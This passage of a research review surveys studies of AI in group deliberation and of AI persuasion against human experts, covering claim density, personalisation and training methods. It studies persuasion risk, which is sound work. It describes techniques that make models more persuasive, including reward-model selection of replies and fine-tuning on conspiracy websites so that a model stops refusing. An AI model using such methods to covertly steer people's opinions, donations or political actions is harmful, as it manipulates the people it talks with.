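Tessler and colleagues checked whether the group statements won approval by pleasing the majority and ignoring everyone else. They placed each opinion and statement on a line between "agree" and "disagree", then estimated how much influence the minority's opinions had on where each statement fell. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average and had 29% of the influence on the first statement. The criticism round raised their influence to 36% on the revised statement, more than their share of the group. Opinions still drifted toward the majority overall. The majority grew in 29 to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26%. Groups that saw more majority-leaning statements did not drift further, which counts against the idea that slanted statements caused the drift.

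The result may not hold for large groups. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had models summarise 1,000 opinions from Americans on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes life. Every model represented people less well if they considered their own view a minority one. A lone dissenter in a group of five supplies a fifth of what the model reads and can then object to the draft, while ten dissenters among a thousand supply 1%. Tessler and colleagues suggest their method could in theory serve hundreds of people at once, but their evidence on minorities comes from groups of five.

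Vagueness is harder to measure. Parents on both sides would probably endorse "Phones should not disrupt lessons" and the school would be no closer to a decision, so high endorsement doesn't show that a summary is a real compromise. Liu and colleagues' check for hidden conflicts would also miss the problem, because a vague sentence contradicts nobody. Some critics object to the goal itself. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas never thought deliberation should be organised to produce consensus, and Palomo Hernández argues that choosing what a system optimises already assumes a view of what deliberation is for.

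A mediator can be given a different goal. In their 2026 essay, Tessler and others suggest statements of the form "the group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", so the school would know what to put to a vote. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy* describes another approach, which produces several statements, each meant to represent an equal share of the group. With 30 parents and three statements, each statement should satisfy ten parents. This keeps the disagreement visible, but it gives the school three answers instead of one.

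On Community Notes, requiring agreement usually means that no note appears. Bertani and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 13% of posts with at least one proposed note ever display one. A filter also holds back notes supported mainly by one side, so an accurate correction can stay hidden because one side dislikes it. Models may get more corrections displayed. In R Street's data, 15.8% of their political notes appeared, compared with 5.7% of human ones, though the choice of posts could again explain part of the gap. The appeal of models' notes also varies with raters' politics. On the scale from 0 to 1, Li and Bakker's model led human writers by about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters, but by only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones.

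## Conversations in which models and people compete to persuade

A persuader tries to bring someone over to one side rather than find words that both sides can accept, as a mediator does. Researchers usually compare models with people by having each argue the same position with different listeners and measuring whose listeners change their minds more. Results before 2026 were mixed, partly because the experiments used very different models, people and tasks.

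### Earlier comparisons

In *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, Huang and Wang (2023) combined the results of 121 randomised experiments, which had 53,977 participants in total. The AI played roles such as virtual assistant, robot journalist or doctor. Overall it was as persuasive as humans, but less effective at changing what participants said they intended to do. The analysis came out in August 2023, too early to include much work on current language models.

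Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 American crowd workers debate questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each worker debated either GPT-4 or another worker, and a program assigned the sides at random. Each debate had four minutes for opening arguments, three for rebuttals and three for conclusions. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The odds that a participant ended up closer to the opponent's side were 22% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 than when it was a human. The 95% interval ran from 16% lower to 77% higher, so the result is consistent with no difference but also with a large advantage for GPT-4.

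GPT-4 did better when it knew the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. The odds of persuasion were then 81% higher than with a human opponent, so when one of the two was more persuasive, it was GPT-4 in 64% of cases (1.81 ÷ 2.81). The original paper also reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with this information than without it. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, withdrew that statement because a calculation error had produced a p-value of 0.04 instead of 0.07.

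This format made persuasion difficult because participants had to defend one side while their opponent argued for the other. They tended to move toward the side they were defending in every condition except the one where GPT-4 had personal information. Salvi and colleagues also told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and the human debaters wrote more.

A quiz gives a clearer measure of influence because the listener either chooses the answer being promoted or doesn't. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, recruited 1,242 people and paid quiz takers for correct answers. Human persuaders earned a bonus when a quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting, and that answer was wrong about half the time. Each question had two options, so a persuader with no influence would succeed on about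 50% of questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 67.5%, which is 17.5 points above that baseline, and the human persuaders succeeded on 59.9%, which is 9.9 points above it.

Quiz takers chose the promoted answer more often with Claude than with a human persuader, by 10.3 percentage points when the answer was wrong and 3.5 when it was right. Claude had less room for a lead on right answers, since quiz takers with a human persuader already chose them 85% of the time. Its overall lead began at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each further question, while the human persuaders' success rate stayed steady. Quiz takers who had confidently rejected one of Claude's wrong answers followed its advice less often afterwards, but rejecting a person's wrong answer made no clear difference to how often they followed that person's advice.

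A follow-up experiment used DeepSeek v3, which was not significantly more persuasive than people overall. However, Liu and colleagues compared it with the human persuaders from the first experiment instead of recruiting new ones. The bonus made these people a better baseline than unpaid volunteers, but they were still amateurs and wrote only about 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70.

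Two other experiments used people with relevant experience. For *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (2025), Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues collected messages from professional political consultants and asked GPT-4 to write messages on the same subjects. Then 4,955 Americans read messages about vaccine mandates, election rigging and deportation. GPT-4's messages moved readers 3.0 points further than the consultants' when arguing for a statement and 2.4 points further when arguing against it. But GPT-4 had a clear lead only on positions associated with the American right. For example, it led by 6.3 points when arguing against vaccine mandates, but had no significant lead when arguing for them. This may be because these consultants had less practice writing for the right.

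In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) entered Llama 3.1 405B in 100 Oxford-style debates, arguing for or against a motion, with 20 experienced debaters as its opponents. Five independent raters judged each debate. Llama won 256 of the 500 verdicts (51.2%) and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters. Allowing for chance, its true win rate could be anywhere from about 47% to 56%. Raters generally scored Llama higher than people for clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same for convincingness, evidence and originality.

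### What the average conceals

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants. The studies measured different things on different scales, so the researchers converted each difference between models and people into standard deviations. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09. On a 100-point attitude scale with a standard deviation of 30, that would be 0.6 points.

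The seven studies include the GPT-4 debates and the Claude quiz, so this result is not independent of the earlier comparisons. The average also combines very different results, and about three quarters of the variation between them was beyond what chance would produce.

The seven studies contained 12 separate comparisons between models and people:

| Model | Comparisons using a single message | Comparisons using a conversation |
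|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 3 |

All the GPT-3 comparisons used single messages and all the Claude comparisons used conversations, so it is hard to tell whether a better model or a better format made the difference. Hölbling and colleagues estimated the effects of model, format and topic together and found that single messages were about half a standard deviation less persuasive than conversations. But they also estimated that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. They estimated six numbers from only 12 results, and they warn that their analysis may have fitted noise.

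Two of the comparisons asked people how effective a message seemed, rather than measuring changes in attitude. The average of nearly zero is therefore a fair summary of the experiments available by May 2025, when the search ended, but a poor estimate of how a newer model would do in conversation.

### How the 2026 experiments worked

In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported a much larger set of experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The four experiments ran between October 2025 and May 2026 and included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 persuadees. Human persuaders took part in about 6,200 conversations, and AI systems handled the rest, including the control group's neutral chats.

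The first three experiments measured attitudes toward ten British policies, including returning the Parthenon Marbles, raising the pension age and banning social media for under-16s. The statements described both the policy and a drawback, such as more people in demanding jobs having to work into their late sixties. Persuadees answered three questions about one policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat, and then answered the questions again. All the persuaders argued for the policy as stated, so a higher rating afterwards meant the persuadee had moved toward the persuader's position.

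A website randomly assigned each persuadee on arrival to an AI persuader, a human persuader or the control group. An AI is available at any hour, but human persuaders have to log in, and persuadees who arrive at different times of day might differ. The researchers therefore opened the study to everyone for the same four-hour window each day. Persuadees sometimes had to wait for a human persuader to become free, but the researchers found that this did not affect AI's lead.

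The two sides took turns writing, and the persuadee could leave after the second turn. The median conversation had six turns and lasted 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell persuadees whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

Between 3.5% and 5% of the persuadees who had found a partner left without giving a final answer. In the first two experiments, this happened more often with human persuaders. Their leaving would make the human persuaders look better than they were if the people who left were the ones most annoyed by the conversation, and worse if they were the ones who had been persuaded. Hackenburg and colleagues recalculated the results under assumptions unfavourable to the AI, and the AI was still more persuasive than the humans.

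The AI persuaders were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20. For the policy discussions, the researchers told all of them to persuade mainly by giving information, the strategy that had worked best in earlier research.

### AI's lead over each group

The human persuaders ranged from unprepared crowd workers to debaters who had practised against the AI. The table gives their pay and preparation. It also gives, in percentage points, their persuasive effect compared with the control group and how much larger the AI's effect was.

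| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Persuasive effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | £24 | 4 days' notice; about 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 21 days' notice; about 8 paid hours of research; about 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
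| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 | About 6 weeks' notice, 16 paid hours and 25 practice conversations in total | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI's leads over the first four groups come from one combined analysis of the three attitude experiments. Its 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters comes from a separate analysis of the first two experiments, so the last row is not exactly comparable with the others.

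In the combined analysis, the AI moved attitudes by about 12.9 points, 2.7 times as far as the random laypeople did and about one and a half times as far as the elite debaters did. Its lead over the debaters was 4.6 points (95% interval 3.1 to 6.1), which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The debaters' lead over the random laypeople was smaller, at 3.6 points.

The selected laypeople came from roughly the best tenth of entrants in the researchers' persuasion tournament, which involved 9,475 conversations over three weeks. They did about as well as the canvassers, who had far more experience and earned almost six times as much an hour. The canvassers may have been at a disadvantage because fundraising for a charity is different from arguing about pensions or the monarchy.

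All the debaters had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and they had competed for an average of 8.9 years. They voted for the policies they thought they could argue best, and the other groups then had to argue the same ones. This gave the debaters an advantage over the other people, which may explain part of the difference between the human groups.

Most of the persuaders had a strong financial incentive to try. The top four in each group won between £250 and £1,000, except among the random laypeople, where the best tenth received £10 each. Selected laypeople and debaters also received up to about £15 per conversation if they matched the AI, and proportionally less if they fell short. The debaters averaged about £8.50 per conversation before coaching. Lack of effort is therefore a much weaker explanation for their defeat than it was in the quiz.

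### Individual persuaders and persuadees

Because group averages could hide a few people who were as persuasive as the AI, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of each human persuader in the first two experiments. This gave 318 estimates for 275 people, since 43 debaters took part both before and after coaching. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, compared with 13.9 points for the AI in the same analysis.

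Each of these estimates rests on only about 13 conversations, so a persuader who happened to meet several open-minded people would look unusually skilled. To reduce the effect of luck, the researchers adjusted each estimate toward the average for the person's group, but this also makes a truly exceptional person look more ordinary. They therefore repeated the analysis without that adjustment, and three of the 318 estimates were significantly higher than the AI's. If every persuader had been exactly as good as the AI, about 16 would have passed the same test by chance.

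The researchers estimated that a new persuader from any of the groups would have less than a one in a thousand chance of beating the AI. That figure assumes ability within each group follows a bell curve, and it is weak evidence about people unlike those in the study. Before coaching, the debaters showed no differences in ability beyond what chance would produce. A champion who wins tournaments by a small margin might need hundreds of conversations to stand out on this measure.

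The AI was ahead on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. It also had a significant lead in 46 of the 49 groups of persuadees examined, which were defined by characteristics such as age, politics and personality. Its lead was larger among people who began less favourable to the policy, at 8.7 points for the 25th percentile of initial support and 3.7 for the 75th. Part of this difference may be due to the scale's upper limit, because someone who starts at 90 can rise by only 10 points. The AI's lead was also somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue, at 7.0 points compared with 5.4.

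### Coaching the debaters

Chess and Go players have improved by studying programs that beat them, and debaters might do the same. Hackenburg and colleagues invited the 56 elite debaters back for two four-hour coaching sessions, and 43 returned. They could practise against the AI, read the instructions it had received and see how far each of their past conversations had moved the persuadee. They could also pick any point in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written in their place.

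With coaching, the debaters wrote 19% longer messages and made more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point. The 95% interval ran from -0.5 to 2.5 points, so the coaching may have made no difference.

The AI's lead over the debaters fell from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 afterwards. The 6.0 is higher than the 4.6 in the main results because this analysis compares the debaters with the AI in their own experiment, while the main analysis uses the AI's average across three experiments. The debaters gained only about one point, so around half of the 1.9-point drop seems to come from slightly weaker AI results in the second experiment.

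The experiment had no group of debaters who returned without coaching, so even the small gain could have come from extra practice or a second chance to research the same ten policies. On the other hand, eight hours is short for people who had spent years learning a different style of argument. The result is evidence against a quick remedy, but it doesn't show how good a person could become after a year of this training.

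### Asking for real money

Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research that found that an AI's effect on people's attitudes does not reliably predict its effect on their behaviour, and that conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to act. The fourth experiment therefore tested whether the people being persuaded would give money away.

The researchers designed this experiment to favour the canvassers. The charity was Save the Children, for which their firm, AppcoUK, had raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Eighteen canvassers took part, for £140 an hour and the same prizes as before. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, the most persuasive model in the earlier experiments. The researchers told it to explain what a donation achieves in practice. The median conversation had five turns and lasted ten minutes, and persuadees then decided how much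 of a £1 bonus to donate.

In the revised version of the paper, from November 2026, people who talked with the AI gave an average of 14.7 percentage points more of the bonus, or nearly 15 pence, than people who talked with the canvassers. An earlier version put the lead at 10.8 points, so press coverage from the summer gives different figures. The AI was clearly ahead in both versions, but such a large change in the results of the same experiment is a reason not to rely heavily on the exact number.

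Persuadees also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. This is surprising, since one would expect experienced fundraisers to seem warmer, but the canvassers could not use their voices or faces to show warmth.

The £1 bonus was small compared with the average of about £36 that the firm's real donors had given. Persuadees had also only just received the money, and they could give it away without entering card details or making a monthly commitment. The experiment is good evidence that AI's advantage can extend from opinions to actions, but it doesn't show that an AI would raise more than a canvasser when people have to spend their own savings.

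### Limits of the comparison

Everyone in these experiments communicated by text, which suits a language model better than it suits people who argue or raise funds by speaking. Hackenburg and colleagues cite other research finding that video was only slightly more persuasive than text for political messages, and that attentive listening during video calls did not make people more persuasive. These findings suggest that speaking might not help the human persuaders much. However, they come from studies of human communication, so they can't show how people would do against an AI that speaks.

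The chat software also restricted the human persuaders. They could not paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply, so even debaters who had spent hours researching a policy had to compose every message during the conversation. These restrictions may matter, because when the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters.

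Persuaders and the people they tried to persuade were strangers. In ordinary life, people often listen to someone because they know them or respect their position. A parent unsure about a phone ban may give more weight to two sentences from a head teacher they trust than to a page of evidence from a stranger online. The experiments did not measure this kind of influence, and the anonymous chat removed it from both sides.

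The persuadees were volunteers who earned about £12 an hour, so they had a reason to read long messages that other people might ignore. All ten policies were British, and an AI's lead could differ in countries where it knows less about local politics or writes the language less fluently. The persuadees also didn't know whether they were talking to an AI. People who knew might resist it, although the researchers cite a study in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their effect.

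The researchers have published their data and code, which lets outsiders check the calculations, but they have released only 24 of the conversations. The UK AI Security Institute, which funded the work and employs several of the researchers, does not allow them to share the rest, because the conversations contain personal details and could help someone train a more persuasive model. This precaution is sensible, but it means other researchers can't read most of what the persuaders wrote or judge how much of the AI's success came from good arguments.

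These limits mainly affect whether the result applies beyond text chats between strangers. They give little reason to doubt it within those chats, where the AI beat every group by a wide margin and on every policy.

### Why the earlier results were closer

Weaker human opponents can't explain why AI did so much better in 2026. It faced debating champions and professional canvassers, who are a harder test than the crowd workers who debated GPT-4. It also beat ordinary crowd workers by a wider margin than it beat the champions.

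Chance explains part of the difference. Each condition in the GPT-4 debates had only 150 debates, and the interval is so wide that the experiment could easily have missed a real lead. But chance is a poor explanation for the gap between the 2026 results and the meta-analysis. With the same assumed standard deviation of 30 points, AI's lead of 8.2 points over random laypeople would be 0.27 standard deviations, three times the upper end of the meta-analysis's interval.

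Message length probably explains much of the difference between these results. GPT-4 had to make its case in one or two sentences at a time and roughly tied with people. The models in 2026 could write as much as they liked and won easily, but only tied with the coached debaters when their messages had to be short and slow. Claude was also ahead of the human persuaders in the quiz, where it wrote about five times as much as they did. But DeepSeek also wrote much more than people in that quiz and had no clear overall lead, so length can't be the whole explanation.

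Persuadees also had different roles. In the GPT-4 debates, they had to defend the opposite position, which probably made them less willing to give it up. In the Oxford-style debates, the raters were spectators, and neither side could question or answer them individually. In 2026, persuadees talked directly with the persuader and had no side to defend, so an AI could respond to their particular doubts.

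Better models and better instructions probably helped too. GPT-3, which accounts for a third of the comparisons in the meta-analysis, is several generations older than Claude Opus 4.6. The 2026 models also all received a strategy that earlier experiments had found effective. None of these studies tested old and new models against the same people with and without a limit on length, so their results can't show how much each change contributed.

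## Why models persuade: quantity of information, training and personalisation

A model might persuade the parent who doubts phone bans by supplying more facts than a person could type in the same time. It might instead succeed by wording its case more confidently, using information about the parent to choose its arguments, or being pleasant to talk to. Limiting the model to short messages should remove its advantage over people if that advantage comes from the quantity of information, but should matter much less if it comes from warmth or a confident tone.

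### Limiting the model's speed and length

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the strongest test in the second of their experiments comparing AI with expert persuaders. In the first, elite debaters wrote an average of 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words and replied in under a second. For the second, the researchers therefore added a restricted AI with targets of 51 words per message and 92 seconds per reply.

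Imposing the delay was easy, but models followed instructions about length only loosely. The researchers corrected for this by adjusting the requested length each day. They set it to (E − p × M) / (1 − p), where E is the target average, p is the share of the sample already collected and M is the average length so far. For example, with a target of 51 words, if the first 40% of messages averaged 60 words, they would ask for (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words. The final average was 55 words.

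| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Turns per conversation | Persuasive effect compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | 6.5 | – |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | 6.4 | −4.2 points |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.7 | −4.1 points |

When the AI was restricted, its 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). Persuadees were assigned to the restricted version at random, so the restrictions very probably caused the drop. Longer conversations can't explain the unrestricted AI's lead, because the restricted AI's conversations had almost as many turns and it only tied with the debaters.

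The experiment changed speed and length together, so it can't show which mattered. A short message has less room for examples and answers to the reader's particular doubts, as well as for facts. Receiving 294 words at once may also leave a reader less time to think of objections than a slow exchange does. Testing long, slow messages and short, fast ones would help separate the effects of length and speed.

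On scales from 0 to 100, persuadees rated the restricted AI about 12 points lower than the unrestricted one both for the strength of its arguments and for how much they felt they had learned. Ratings for feeling understood and for enjoyment each fell by between 6 and 7 points, and the AI seemed 7.5 points more human. The loss of information was therefore the most noticeable change, but people also liked the conversation less, so warmth may have contributed to the AI's original lead.

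### Counting the claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think the limits worked mainly by reducing claim density. They used a program to pick out every fact-checkable claim persuaders made. The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation and the restricted AI about 12. The debaters made far fewer than either. Coaching raised their count by 1.6 claims, or 54%, which implies a rise from about 3 to about 4.6.

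The researchers then compared the average number of claims with the average persuasive effect in 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI. They used the logarithm of the number of claims, so going from 5 claims to 10 counts the same as going from 20 to 40. A straight line fitted the averages closely, accounting for 89% of the variance in persuasive effect between the groups (R² = 0.89). The fit was about as good among the human groups alone and among the AI groups alone.

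The researchers also checked whether AI was still more persuasive than people after adjusting for the number of claims each made. When they left out the restricted AI, people were 0.9 points behind AI, with an interval from 3.0 points behind to 1.1 ahead. The gaps before adjustment were between 4 and 8 points, so the number of claims could account for most of AI's lead. When they included the restricted AI, people were 1.4 points ahead after adjustment. Both adjusted differences could be due to chance.

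The debaters' counts are consistent with the second result. The restricted AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was only as persuasive as they were. If only the number of claims mattered, it should have been more persuasive. So either the debaters' claims were more effective, or something else about their conversations made up for having fewer.

The correlation doesn't show that adding claims makes a conversation more persuasive. The researchers randomly assigned persuadees to persuaders, but not the number of claims, and the groups that made more claims also differed in other ways, such as skill and preparation. A fit of 0.89 across 13 averages is also weak evidence about individual conversations, where much of the variation may come from the persuadee. Coaching partly tests whether adding claims helps. It raised the debaters' number of claims by half but their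 persuasive effect by only one point, a gain that chance could explain.

Hackenburg and colleagues did find that the number of claims was more closely related to persuasion than the number of words. They leave open three explanations for why it might matter:

- Each claim might add a little to the case. The parent would be moved slightly by the figures on test scores, then slightly more by those on attendance.
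- A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person cares about. A parent who is worried only about bullying may ignore nine claims about grades and respond to the tenth.
- People might treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without examining each one.

If the second explanation is right, a persuader who knew what the parent cared about could do as well with one claim as with ten. If the third is right, even trivial claims would help.

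### Confident wording and storytelling

The quiz experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet supports a different explanation, which is emphatic wording. Liu and colleagues counted "maximisers", words like "completely" and "totally" that express the highest degree. Claude used them at a higher rate than the human persuaders did, and quiz takers were more likely to follow persuaders who used more of them. The researchers estimated that this accounted for about 1.4 points of Claude's lead of nearly 8 points.

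When they analysed five features of the text together, only maximisers made a statistically clear contribution to Claude's lead. The estimate for the number of words was larger, at 4.8 points, but its interval ran from −1.4 to 10.9. Nearly all the long messages came from Claude, so the data could not separate the effect of length from the effects of Claude's other characteristics, and the result is weak evidence that length did not contribute. DeepSeek used more maximisers than Claude but was less persuasive overall.

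Confident wording also does not explain the 2026 results. In the experiments with expert persuaders, the AI used fewer maximisers than people did, and adjusting for this and two other markers of confidence or caution did not reduce its lead. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied mainly on stories, their partner's values or careful listening rather than on information. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied on information, and the AI's lead over them was 6.0 points.

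### Model size, training and instructions

Comparing models with one another helps explain what makes some of them more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, did this with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Science published the study in December 2025. It measured attitudes in the same way as the later work with expert persuaders. The table shows how much each change added to the persuasive effect:

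| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | 1.6 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| A second model choosing the most persuasive reply, for Llama models | 2.3 |
| The same method, for GPT and Grok models | 0.6 |
| Training Llama models to copy persuasive conversations | 0.3 (could be chance) |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of simply to be persuasive | 2.3 |
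| Information about the persuadee | 0.4 |

Model size affected persuasiveness, but post-training affected it more. The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size and differed mainly in the post-training OpenAI gave them. The gap in persuasiveness between them was larger than the 3.2-point gain predicted from training a model with a hundred times more computing power.

The researchers also tried post-training designed for persuasion. In one method, they trained Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. In the other, they trained a reward model to predict how far a reply would move the persuadee. At each turn the persuader wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked one. Choosing replies this way raised the effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the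 older GPT-4o, so a persuasive system doesn't require one of the largest models. The method helped commercial models less, perhaps because their possible replies were more alike.

In each conversation, the model also received one of eight instructions, chosen at random. Telling it to provide facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction to "be as persuasive as you can". Two methods from research on human persuasion did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the listener's views. The facts instruction led the newer GPT-4o to make more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. Because the instructions were random, these results are better evidence for the role of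 information than the comparison between people and AI. But an instruction can also change a model's tone and choice of arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that, across all the changes they tested, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the differences in effect.

A later experiment with the same facts instruction did not find the same benefit. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people, using two American issues: the minimum wage and college fees for illegal immigrants. In the second of their two experiments, every model argued against the persuadee's existing view. These are the effects on the share of people who supported the model's side, in percentage points:

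| Model | Told only to persuade | Told to use facts and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Averaged over all the models, the facts instruction made no clear difference. The individual figures are imprecise, but GPT-4.1 also did worse with the instruction in the first experiment, so GPT-5's drop is unlikely to be due to chance. In the earlier study, by contrast, GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o gained most from the instruction. The two studies used different models, issues and countries, and neither shows which of these differences explains the conflicting results.

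Chen and colleagues then had a model rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten persuasive techniques. Citing sources and numbers had almost no relationship with how far people's views moved. Calls to action, such as suggesting that the person phone a politician, had the strongest positive relationship, and openly rebutting the person had the strongest negative one. These ratings don't establish what caused the change, because a model may suggest phoning a politician only after the person has begun to agree, and may keep rebutting someone because they still disagree. Even so, the results are a reason to doubt that filling a conversation with evidence is always the best approach.

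### Training a model in stages

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, looked more closely at training. They started from a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and trained it in three stages:

1. They trained it on web pages about conspiracy theories, because it otherwise refused to make texts more persuasive.
2. They trained it on a collection of persuasive arguments.
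3. They showed it pairs of arguments for the same claim, one of which had changed readers' ratings much more than the other, and trained it to favour the more effective one. This is called preference optimisation.

The researchers randomly divided 835 Americans into five groups, and each group read texts on ten political issues. Three groups read texts from the model, each after a different one of the three stages. The fourth read texts from GPT-4, and the fifth read texts from a neutral source. The second stage increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations over the first, and the third added another 0.03. GPT-4's texts changed attitudes no more than the neutral ones.

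This seems to contradict the 2025 study, in which imitating persuasive conversations made no clear difference but using data on which replies worked best helped. But the 2025 study compared its trained models with ordinary chat models, while Dalmiere and colleagues compared theirs with a model that had just been trained on conspiracy websites. Some of their improvement may have come from undoing that training. Their third stage also changed the model itself, whereas the 2025 study's reward model compared a dozen finished replies at every turn of a live conversation. With about 167 people per group, their experiment could easily have missed a small benefit from preference optimisation.

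### How much personal information adds

Personalisation has worried researchers most, because a model could easily write a different message for every voter. In *Levers*, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of using personal information. They put the person's initial rating and the reasons for it into the model's instructions, trained models on conversations that included personal details, and gave such details to the reward model. In the last two, the details included age, gender, education, politics and trust in AI. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and no single method added more than one point.

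In the debates with GPT-4, the model's odds of persuasion were 49% higher with personal information than without it, according to the correction by Salvi and colleagues, and the interval ran from 3% lower to 128% higher. The larger figure, an 81% increase in the odds, compares GPT-4 with personal information to human debaters without it, so it includes any advantage GPT-4 had without the information.

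The effects in the two studies can be compared in standard deviations. Dalmiere and colleagues use a standard conversion, which multiplies the natural logarithm of the odds ratio by √3/π, or about 0.55. For the GPT-4 debates this gives 0.22 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.45. If ratings in the 2025 study had a standard deviation of about 30 points, its effect of 0.43 points is 0.014 standard deviations. The estimate for the GPT-4 debates is about 15 times larger, but its interval is wide enough to include the 2025 estimate, so the results are compatible. The 2025 study is far more precise because it had tens of thousands of participants.

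The effects may also really differ. GPT-4 had to keep its messages very short in the debates, so choosing the right argument mattered more. Models in the 2025 study could make several arguments and adapt to what the person wrote, so a profile may have added little to what they could find out during the conversation. This fits the idea that a long list of claims is more likely to include one that suits the person, although neither study tested it.

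A single message can't adapt to a reply, so personal information might be more useful there. In four studies with 1,788 participants in total, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that messages ChatGPT matched to people's psychological profiles were significantly more influential than unmatched ones. But GPT-4's texts in the experiment on training stages were also personalised, and they did no better than neutral text. The evidence supports a small average benefit from giving a model a profile, but it provides little information about a chatbot that has talked with someone for months and remembers what they said.

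### Changing opinions and getting people to act

Most of these experiments measured opinions, but campaigns usually want people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 participants in total, in which models tried to persuade British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, animal welfare and child poverty. A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address on a separate website and agreed to receive emails from the organisation.

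Talking with a persuasive AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with the control group. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most people to sign. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second. With so few versions, a moderate relationship is still possible. By a standard approximation, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5 in the first experiment and from −0.6 to 0.8 in the second.

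In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight strategies. Giving facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at producing signatures, which it increased by 16.2 points. Getting people to plan when and how they would act increased signatures by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of growing commitments increased them by 20.6. A model that could combine all the strategies increased them most, by 23.7. The versions people felt they had learned most from also changed opinions most, but they did not produce more signatures.

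Information still had a large effect, at 16.2 points. In the first experiment it was also about as good as the other instructions at getting signatures. It often has an advantage in changing opinions, but it seems to have none in getting people to act. One reason may be that the AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but increased signatures mainly among those who did. Supporters who haven't signed yet accept the case, but may need a reason to act now.

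A difference in the kind of information used may explain why this seems to conflict with the fundraising experiment, in which Claude used information and raised far more than the professional canvassers. The facts in the petition experiments described the problem, such as how many children live in poverty, whereas Claude's fundraising instructions called for facts about what a donation achieves. Hackenburg and colleagues chose this strategy because of the petition results. Compared with the control group, Claude's donors gave an extra 21.3% of their bonus, and the canvassers' donors gave an extra 6.6%.

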